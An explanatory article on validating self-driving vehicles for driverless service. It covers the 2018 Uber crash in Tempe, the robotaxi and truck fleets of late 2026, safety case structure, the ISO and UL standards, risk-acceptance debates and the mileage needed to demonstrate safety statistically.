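# Taking self-driving vehicles from prototype to large-scale service: safety cases, cybersecurity and robustness

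## What separates a prototype from a driverless fleet

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself in traffic, responding to what its sensors detect. For years developers have run such vehicles on public roads as prototypes, usually with a trained employee behind the wheel. As of late 2026, several companies also sell rides and haul freight with nobody behind the wheel. The two kinds of vehicle look much the same from the pavement, but a developer has to know more about a vehicle before putting it into driverless service than before testing it as a prototype.

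The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic conditions that the developer designed the ADS to handle. A safety driver sits in the vehicle during testing, watches the ADS and takes over when needed. Driverless operation means driving on public roads with nobody responsible for the driving, either in the vehicle or at a remote wheel.

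SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives with varying amounts of help. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over. At Level 4, the main concern here, the ADS also handles the fallback when something goes wrong, and FAME's *Level 4* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, specifies that no user is expected to step in. A Level 4 system does this only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, while Level 5 would have no such limit. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, describes a stated level and ODD as a promise to the public about what a feature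 can do. Because the level reflects what the maker intends, an unreliable prototype and a working robotaxi can both be Level 4, which makes the level a poor guide to maturity.

### The chain from sensor to brake

Most ADSs work as a chain. Cameras, radar (which measures distance with radio waves) and lidar (which uses laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software finds and labels objects in the data, and prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software picks a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions, and control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. An error early in the chain carries through to the later steps. If the perception software mislabels a person and the prediction is wrong as a result, the car can hit her even when the planning software works correctly.

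One such chain is on public record in unusual detail. In 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing modified Volvo XC90s in Tempe, Arizona, each with one roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. After one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the software's log almost moment by moment in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

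### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at 9:58 p.m., where there was no crosswalk, as a self-driving car approached at about 44 mph. The car's sensors worked, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 350 feet away.

The perception software then labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a vehicle again. It switched between those two labels for about a second, then settled for a while on bicycle. Uber's design discarded an object's movement history whenever its label changed, so after each change the software treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label held for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane with the traffic. Neither prediction put her directly in front of the car. Even if the software had labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have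 predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It would have needed to track her steadily as a pedestrian to make that prediction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was a need for braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second so that the software could rule out a false alarm or the safety driver could act. It did not alert the driver when that second began. Based on the logged speeds, the car was then about 20 metres from her, roughly the distance it needed to stop at the 0.92 g that police measured on that road. The pause used up most of that distance. When the pause ended,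 the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had also disabled a backup, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup switched these off whenever the ADS drove, because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system working. The car missed her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favored the factory system, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain also suggested that the system would have helped.

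That left the safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor as the probable cause.

The NTSB investigators, however, treated the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it seldom fails. She had completed that test loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The research the NTSB reviewed, in fields from air traffic control to ship navigation, suggests that people become worse at catching automation's failures as the automation improves.

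Uber had done little to counter this. About five months before the crash it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras recorded its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. In the reviews they did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager; the head of operations filled that role without a background in safety. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, meaning the processes a company uses to set safety policy, assess risks, check that its controls work and train its people.

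### What a supervised test can prove

Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash, yet the software could not properly anticipate someone crossing mid-block, a situation the drivers told investigators they encountered in their work. The safety record of those trips reflects the software and the driver together, and the driver's contribution cannot be cleanly separated afterwards. Once a person takes over, nobody observes what the ADS would have done. Simulation can estimate it, but has problems of its own.

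The presence of a person also shapes the design. A one-second pause before braking makes some sense only if someone is in the seat to use it. A driverless version therefore needs different emergency behaviour, and miles driven with the old behaviour are evidence about a system that nobody should release. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept each object's movement history when its label changed, and accounted for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. I think this shows little more than that the fault could be fixed, since the engineers knew which case the software had to pass.

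Supervised testing is still useful because it finds faults, and takeovers show engineers where to look. Uber's programme was also lax, and two alert drivers under live monitoring, the arrangement Uber adopted when it resumed testing, would probably have prevented this death. But a well-run programme has a cleaner record partly because its people are better at catching the software's mistakes, and the company plans to remove them.

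A driverless vehicle also has to stay within its operating limits without a driver's help. Uber's software would not engage off its mapped routes, but its drivers were responsible for respecting the limits on weather. The limits also keep changing as the software develops. Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in April 2025. By its February 2026 account, its first software release covered Dallas to Houston, the second added night driving, the third added El Paso, and the fourth added routes to Phoenix along with rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had constrained its driverless work in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time in 2025, which gave it a commercial reason to widen the limits. Aurora reports running more than four million tests before it cleared the fourth release. A new release needs that sort of effort because the existing evidence was gathered on the old software.

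| | Prototype with a safety driver | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Who catches errors | The safety driver, if watching | The ADS and its built-in backups |
| Vehicles sharing one piece of software | Tens; Uber kept 40 cars in Tempe | Hundreds or thousands |
| Who chooses the routes and the weather | The developer, who can keep the cars indoors | Customers choose the trips; the operator sets the outer limits |
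| How often software changes | As often as engineers like, with a person covering new faults | In validated releases; Aurora made four in about ten months |
| What an error costs | Usually a takeover and a log entry; in Tempe, a life | Possibly a crash, with the same fault in every vehicle on that release |
| What evidence the developer owes | That the testing is safe: attentive drivers and working backups | That the ADS is acceptably safe alone across its ODD, argued in a safety case |

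### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the American market. On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026). Waymo keeps its exact fleet figures private, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in some newer cities (reproduced in Herger's German version, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, 2026). The city estimates add up to at least 3,600, reasonably close to the total of roughly 4,000 that Stumpf reported on 20 October in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing Semafor. Semafor's unnamed sources also gave a figure of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

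The firmest trip count comes from California's state regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 357,000 a week, with no passenger aboard for nearly half the miles. Waymo's service area is growing along with its ridership. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company was adding that area across five metropolitan areas within a week.

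Tesla's fleet is harder to size. Texas makes operators list their automated vehicles, and Tesla's entry rose from 42 in late May to 1,302 on 10 November (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026). A week later it stood at 1,507, against Waymo's 1,321 (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). But the register includes vehicles a company is authorized to run, whether or not they carry passengers. Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities total about 500 cars, and growth since then seems unlikely to explain the whole difference from the 1,321 registered. Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by late November (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Riders' sightings will miss some cars, so the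 number in service probably lies between 518 and 1,107.

Tesla also operates at both stages. According to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026), its service has run around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida since 12 November, while its San Francisco Bay Area cars still operate under supervision. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, compares this with more than 200 million for Waymo and notes that Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes supervised driving. After Tempe that is a serious ambiguity, because supervised miles don't show how the cars perform without supervision.

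Zoox, an Amazon company, carries riders in a purpose-built vehicle that also has no steering wheel. In China, the main operators are Baidu (through Apollo Go), Pony.ai and WeRide.

Driverless trucking is at an earlier stage. Aurora told shareholders on 28 October that it expects to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. It had a little over 20 newly built trucks about to join the fleet and expected to reach 20 a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add about 80 to those 20, so roughly half of the 200 would have to come from trucks already running or built in November. Aurora has also spoken of 30,000 trucks by 2030, which for now is an ambition.

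## What a safety case must contain

A company that removes the safety driver needs a reason to believe that the vehicle can operate safely without one. Developers set out that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Aurora's four million tests are evidence, but a safety case must also explain what each kind of test shows, why the tests cover the conditions that matter, and what could make the results misleading.

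Engineers in other industries wrote safety cases long before robotaxis existed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the wording ADS developers use comes from a British defence standard. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice partly to inquiries into disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Waymo's case covers its driverless ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance as well as the driving software, but not testing with a safety driver.

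### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report, a calculation or a log from the road. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. For example, completing 10,000 simulated pedestrian scenarios without a collision supports the claim only if the simulated people move as real people do, the simulated sensors miss what real sensors miss, and the scenarios include the difficult cases. Each of these conditions is also a claim that needs evidence.

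Because claims branch in this way, safety engineers often draw them as a tree. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), puts each claim, or goal, in a rectangle. A parallelogram beneath it holds the strategy for splitting the goal into smaller ones. Circles at the ends of the branches hold the evidence. Rounded boxes give context, such as the ODD, and ovals state assumptions. A small diamond under a goal marks it as not yet supported.

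One claim in a safety case might be that the vehicle avoids or mitigates collisions with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The figures in this example are illustrative. The context is one software release on city streets with a 25 mph limit. The assumptions are that the road is dry and the tyres are sound, so the car can slow at 7 m/s², and that hard braking will not cause a worse crash from behind.

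The car's speed matters most here. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to begin braking, and then slows at rate *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. Suppose *t* is half a second and a woman comes into view 10 metres ahead. At 25 mph the car hits her at about 18 mph. At 15 mph it stops more than 3 metres short of her. If she appears only 5 metres ahead, even the slower car hits her at about 10 mph, so the claim has to include mitigating collisions as well as avoiding them. The argument therefore covers everything the car must do, starting before anyone is visible.

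| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car slows to 15 mph where parked vehicles hide the kerb | Speeds logged beside parked vehicles; tests of the planning rule |
| It starts braking within half a second of a person coming into view | Track tests with moving dummies, by day and night; labelled road recordings |
| It allows for the person walking on into its lane, at a crosswalk or anywhere else | Simulations that vary her path and speed; replays of recorded encounters |
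| The brakes deliver 7 m/s², including after any single fault | Brake tests; tests in which engineers disable one component at a time |
| When the car cannot stop, the risk of serious injury stays below a stated limit | Simulated impact speeds, combined with injury data from past crashes |

Suppose a reviewer notices that every dummy in the track tests was adult-sized and stepped out from behind an ordinary car. An adult's head and shoulders show above the bonnet, so the software could detect the dummy before it stepped out. A delivery van would hide a child completely until the child stepped out. If the car then took a full second to begin braking, it would need 9.9 of the 10 metres to stop, and on a slightly damp road it would hit the child. A delay of that size is realistic, because the software in Tempe spent about a second switching between two labels for the same woman.

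This doubt defeats the second sub-claim and leaves the top claim unsupported, even though every test result is accurate. The developer can run new tests with vans and child-sized dummies, make the car slow further beside tall vehicles, or exclude some streets. It can also record the remaining risk and argue that it is acceptable. More tests of the old kind would not resolve the doubt.

### How hazards enter the argument

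Whoever wrote that branch had to know beforehand that people step out from behind parked vehicles. Engineers find such dangers through hazard analysis, and the established automotive method starts from malfunctions. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers list what could go wrong with each electrical or electronic function and rate the result in three ways. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 to S3. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, from E0 to E4. Controllability is how easily the people involved could avert the harm, from C0 to C3, with C3 meaning the harm is hardest to avert.

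Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorously the company must develop and test the parts concerned. For example, a fault that makes a car drift slowly out of its lane could kill someone (S3), and cars spend much of their time beside other traffic (E4). Nearly all attentive drivers holding the wheel could correct the drift (C1), so the fault rates level B. Without a driver, the same fault should be rated C3, which gives level D, the strictest, and the developer must provide far more evidence about the steering.

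Other road users may still get out of the way, so some controllability remains. It is harder to decide whether a developer can claim credit for the ADS controlling a hazard itself, for instance by detecting the drift and stopping. Favarò and colleagues described this question as still under discussion in 2023, and Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for vehicles with no driver. A developer that claims such credit has to show that the fault cannot also disable the backup.

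An ADS can work as built and still be unsafe on the road. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Koopman and Widen distinguish incomplete requirements from technical limits, such as a radar pulse that produces no return. Uber's software in Tempe had an incomplete requirement, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only at crosswalks. In SOTIF terms, the woman crossing away from a crosswalk was a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness into hazardous behaviour.

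SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can fix a known hazardous scenario or keep the vehicle away from it. The developer has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios on roads, in crash records and in simulation until it can argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen describe one such scenario, in which a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into the bus. Engineers can test for articulated buses once they know about the problem, but no test can directly count the hazardous scenarios that are still unknown.

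System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is another way to find hazards. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the vehicle, what commands each controller gives and what information it gets back. For every command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these, including when every component works.

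STPA can identify dangers that a list of component faults could easily miss. In the Tempe crash, Uber's one-second delay meant that the brake command came too late, though no single part had failed. Koopman and Widen also recount how a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, and STPA has the analyst ask when it would not be. The method still relies on people to identify those cases, and it does not estimate how often they will arise.

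### What the standards contribute

Much of this vocabulary comes from a handful of standards, whose current editions Loba, Graubohm and colleagues cite in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026).

| Standard | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018, functional safety | Analysis of faults; integrity levels; a safety case for functional safety | Full international standard; established practice across the car industry |
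| ISO 21448:2022, SOTIF | Analysis of design weaknesses and triggering conditions | Full international standard |
| UL 4600 (2023), autonomous products | What a safety case for the whole system should address, with long lists of prompts | American national standard; a company may use it as guidance without certification |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025, automated driving | Design, verification and validation for Levels 3 and 4, drawing the other standards together | Technical specification, a step below a full standard |
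| ISO/PAS 8800:2024, artificial intelligence | Safety of machine-learned parts, including training data and monitoring in use | Publicly available specification, an earlier and more provisional form |

The five standards are not laws, but they carry legal weight when a regulation refers to them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a court asks whether a manufacturer followed accepted practice. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity.

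The two older ISO standards leave gaps that the others are meant to fill. ISO 26262 covers injuries from malfunctions and, as Koopman and Widen note, does not explicitly require adding up the risks from unrelated hazards. A vehicle could therefore have a hundred hazards whose risks are each tolerable but intolerable in total. UL 4600 highly recommends adding them up, and it also counts losses such as property damage. But it lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe", so a company could follow the standard while using a weak definition. ULSE, which publishes UL 4600, describes it as a framework for building a safety case, without required criteria for testing.

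ISO/TS 5083 comes closest to an overall plan for an ADS. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, say that it adds risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after deployment, and that developers can combine it with UL 4600. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, say that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses whether the training and test data for the machine-learned parts are good enough and cover the right conditions. In the pedestrian example, a developer following ISO/PAS 8800 would check how many training images show children half hidden by vans.

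### Safer on average, and for whom

The top-level claim in a safety case must cover the vehicle as a whole. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Because that definition gives no numerical threshold, developers choose acceptance criteria, the tests a system must pass before they call its remaining risk reasonable.

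*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several criteria for acceptable risk from other sectors. One requires a company to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Another, from French practice, requires a new system to be generally at least as good as the one it replaces. For self-driving cars, the preferred criterion is a "positive risk balance", which requires the cars to do less harm than human drivers.

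The simplest version of that test compares averages, and a fleet can pass it while making some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 serious injuries per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet drives the same distance on the same streets.

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles (invented figures) | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 30 | −63% |
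| Pedestrians | 15 | 24 | +60% |
| Cyclists | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Total | 100 | 58 | −42% |

The fleet prevents 42 serious injuries overall, but pedestrians suffer nine more. That could happen if the software is excellent at avoiding other cars but slow to recognise people at night. The benefits go largely to people in vehicles, some of whom chose to ride, while pedestrians had no say. The fleet meets the standard of "safer on average" but might not meet that of "absence of unreasonable risk", depending on whether the safety case includes a criterion for pedestrians.

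Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that a good average safety record is not enough. His 2024 slides present a better net result than a human driver's as only a starting point. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), which he wrote with the law professor William Widen, adds that a developer must avoid shifting risk onto other people, avoid negligent driving and follow the industry's safety standards. A robotaxi that runs a red light and hits someone has driven negligently, however many crashes the fleet has prevented elsewhere. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that companies should satisfy such constraints before optimising for safety or profit.

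Some of his evidence concerns harm that crash averages leave out, such as a fire engine arriving late because a robotaxi blocked it. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, which probably explains part of the concentration there.

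Koopman also doubts that an average can settle a decision to deploy. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he points out that a good record does not guarantee safety once a software update introduces a serious fault. American enforcement already partly follows this reasoning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, looks for patterns of dangerous behaviour and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's net benefit. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

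The main argument against strict conditions is that they lead to more deaths by delaying deployment. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, modelled different deployment dates and found that releasing cars when they are somewhat safer than human drivers saves more lives over thirty years than waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent better. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) contrasts this result with a proposal from Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously hurt in crashes. The proposal would require a fleet to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial deployment, and no less safe than they are in any operating environment. Less capable systems could still run supervised pilots, with example thresholds of two and four times safer.

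The newsletter's author, who contributed to the proposal and endorses it, suggests that Waymo already meets the tenfold average. Over more than 220 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The first is about a seventeenfold improvement, but the second is less than sixfold. Since the rule covers injury and crash rates as well as deaths, Waymo would fall short on crashes with any injury.

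He is more critical of the "never worse" condition, because small groups produce few injuries to count. If the invented fleet were exactly as safe for pedestrians as human drivers are, chance alone would produce 24 or more pedestrian injuries about 2 percent of the time, so the result in the table is fairly strong evidence of a problem. After only 10 million miles, however, the expected number would be 1.5, and an equally safe fleet would injure two or more pedestrians 44 percent of the time. A regulator that suspended the fleet at that point would often be reacting to chance.

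He proposes judging each environment by more common events, such as minor crashes, insurance claims and illegal manoeuvres, and agreeing beforehand how much data a judgement needs. That seems the best way to keep Koopman's constraint while making it workable. It also suits a safety case, because a developer can measure how late the car detects pedestrians at night long before enough of them are hurt for the problem to show up in the statistics.

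RAND's argument has less force against this version because it concerns how much safer than human drivers a fleet should be on average. A condition for pedestrians would often mean fixing a particular fault or keeping the cars off certain streets at night. If the fix took years, the delay would do harm, and the developer would have to defend the trade-off openly.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and both use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds it unclear how a manufacturer following these rules should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

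### What Waymo has published, and what TÜV SÜD checked

A 2023 Waymo paper by Favarò and colleagues describes in unusual detail how the company builds its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the hazards considered below it fall into three classes. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the platform itself. Behavioural hazards, such as driving too close to a cyclist, come from how the vehicle drives. In-service operational hazards, such as a malicious person getting into a car, come from running the service.

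The classes overlap, and one hazard may need several remedies. Waymo's examples include sensor cleaning systems and limiting speed where something blocks the view. The speed restriction is the first sub-claim in the pedestrian example.

For behavioural hazards, the paper sorts acceptance criteria along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the Waymo vehicle started the conflict or responded to someone else's surprising move
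- whether the criterion concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the ADS is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates

The dimensions help a reviewer see what a piece of evidence leaves out. In one test programme, Waymo puts its software through potential collisions and compares the results with a model of an attentive human driver. The programme covers only a fault-free ADS in conflicts that someone else started, and its evidence is weaker for the most severe crashes. Waymo therefore needs other methods to fill these gaps.

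The last dimension bears on Koopman and Widen's complaint that Waymo's public messages about safety rely mainly on the comparison with human drivers. Favarò and colleagues take a position closer to Koopman and Widen's, warning that overall rates can hide poor performance in a single scenario. They want criteria for both overall rates and individual scenarios. Waymo has since described twelve criteria that it checks before a release.

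Each acceptance criterion then gets two supporting claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Waymo writes the claims in tables instead of GSN diagrams because it finds plain language easier to use and maintain. Each row has space for the argument, the evidence, its limitations and a counter-argument. In the counter-argument, the author must name an alternative and explain why Waymo rejected it.

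The paper does not include the safety case itself. Favarò and colleagues call the paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the evidence column in their template links to internal documents. An outsider can judge whether the method is sensible but can't check whether a given claim about pedestrians is true. The company's summary, *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, presents the method as a benchmark for safety cases across the industry.

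In 2025 Waymo brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit how it manages the safety case. By Waymo's account, the auditors reviewed its policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and running the overall process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed those policies consistently. The auditors compared their findings with a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure of such cases. Waymo says it met both. TÜV SÜD separately audited the remote assistance programme, with a site visit of several days.

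According to that account, the auditors examined whether Waymo has a sound procedure for making and checking claims, and whether its staff follow it. The account does not mention them testing a car, recalculating a crash rate or deciding whether Waymo's acceptance criteria are strict enough. The audit has some value, because outsiders have little reason to trust the conclusions of a company that ignores its own procedures. But a company could follow a good procedure and still test with the wrong dummies, so the audit should not count as independent confirmation that the vehicles are safe.

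### Three objections and the remedies on offer

The oldest objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because its preparers assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service must already be safe. Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route could have led to the same mistaken assumption.

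Waymo tries to limit bias in its safety case by including a column for counter-arguments. The safety case team also did not develop the methods it writes about, and an additional internal reviewer looks for bias. Because all of these people work for Waymo, these measures guard better against engineers' attachment to their own methods than against company pressure to launch.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for doubts part of the argument. Authors must record "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step in the reasoning might be wrong, and then refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The missing child-sized dummies would be a defeater. No credible new information should be able to overturn the finished case, which is a demanding standard for a vehicle on public roads.

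The framework also allows only five kinds of reasoning step, which Chen and colleagues describe, and the pedestrian example uses all of them. Concretion makes a vague claim specific, as when "avoids collisions" becomes a braking time of half a second. Substitution replaces one claim with another, so that a claim about performance with dummies stands in for one about performance with people. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation gives the stopping distances, and evidence incorporation attaches the test results. A step can carry a side claim that justifies it. For the substitution, the side claim would be that dummies look the same as people to the sensors, and writing it down makes it more likely that someone will ask whether it holds for children.

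Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, find that Assurance 2.0 still has no standard way to make sure that a case covers everything, and that keeping a large case current by hand takes a great deal of time. They propose templates that cover people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings at each stage of development. These can reveal missing entries, but not whether the doubts recorded are the important ones.

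Unpublished evidence is a harder problem, because companies have commercial and security reasons to keep test data private. Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good automated driving system. Koopman asks companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results, which would at least stop them from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo propose ways to judge how well the evidence supports each claim. Someone outside the company still needs to see that evidence on the public's behalf, and an auditor or regulator could do so without publishing it.

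The remaining objection is about timing, since Loba and colleagues find that car companies widely treat the safety argument as something to complete after the design is finished. By then, fixing a gap in the argument may require an expensive redesign, and engineers who already have a lot of evidence will tend to build the argument around it. This criticism partly applies to Waymo, whose team derived many of the claims from test methods the company already used. Favarò and colleagues defend that order because it keeps the case consistent with what staff actually do. Their five dimensions should expose some of the gaps if reviewers are willing to ask for tests that Waymo doesn't yet run.

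Loba and colleagues, whose team includes engineers from the truck maker TRATON and the mobility company MOIA, want developers to build the argument alongside the requirements from the start. Before anyone has much evidence, a first version follows the requirements and shows what the engineers will need to prove. In later versions, they add detail as the design settles, remove branches that don't apply and fill in missing ones. If nobody can say how they would support a claim, the team learns this while it can still change the design.

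They illustrate the process with a driverless truck that must respond safely when it leaves its ODD, which excludes heavy snow. Their starting template included claims that the truck reads the conditions correctly and recognises when they exceed its limits. Working through the example, they added a claim that this recognition triggers a manoeuvre to a safe stop. Without it, the truck could detect a snowstorm and drive on. The example is small, and they have not tested whether the process catches more faults than the usual one.

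After deployment, the operator uses the same argument to decide what to monitor. Loba and colleagues attach a safety performance indicator to the claim about snow that measures how often the truck fails to detect heavy snowfall. If that rate crosses its threshold, engineers have to find out why. They may only need to correct a badly set threshold. If the truck really is failing to detect snow, they may have to change its sensors or narrow its ODD, and then revise the argument to match.

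## How many miles it takes to show safety

The top claim in a safety case concerns harm to people, so the most direct evidence for it would be a long record of driving with very little harm. The record has to be long because deaths are rare even with human drivers, at about one per 90 million miles in the United States. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

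### Driving without a death

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. Its true death rate, λ per mile, is unknown, but a high rate would make this record unlikely. The usual way to calculate how unlikely is to treat deaths as a Poisson process, in which they happen independently and at a steady average rate. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is then e^(−λ*n*).

Setting that chance to 5 percent gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is about 3, so λ ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of at least one death would have been more than 95 percent. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. After 100 million miles without a death, for example, the bound is 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

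The fleet has to drive 3/λ miles to bring the bound down to the human rate, where λ is now the human rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

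The current death rate gives nearly the same answer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the distance about 272 million miles. The distance grows as human driving gets safer. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises it to about 294 million miles. If the fleet had one death, it would need about 430 million miles at the 2025 rate.

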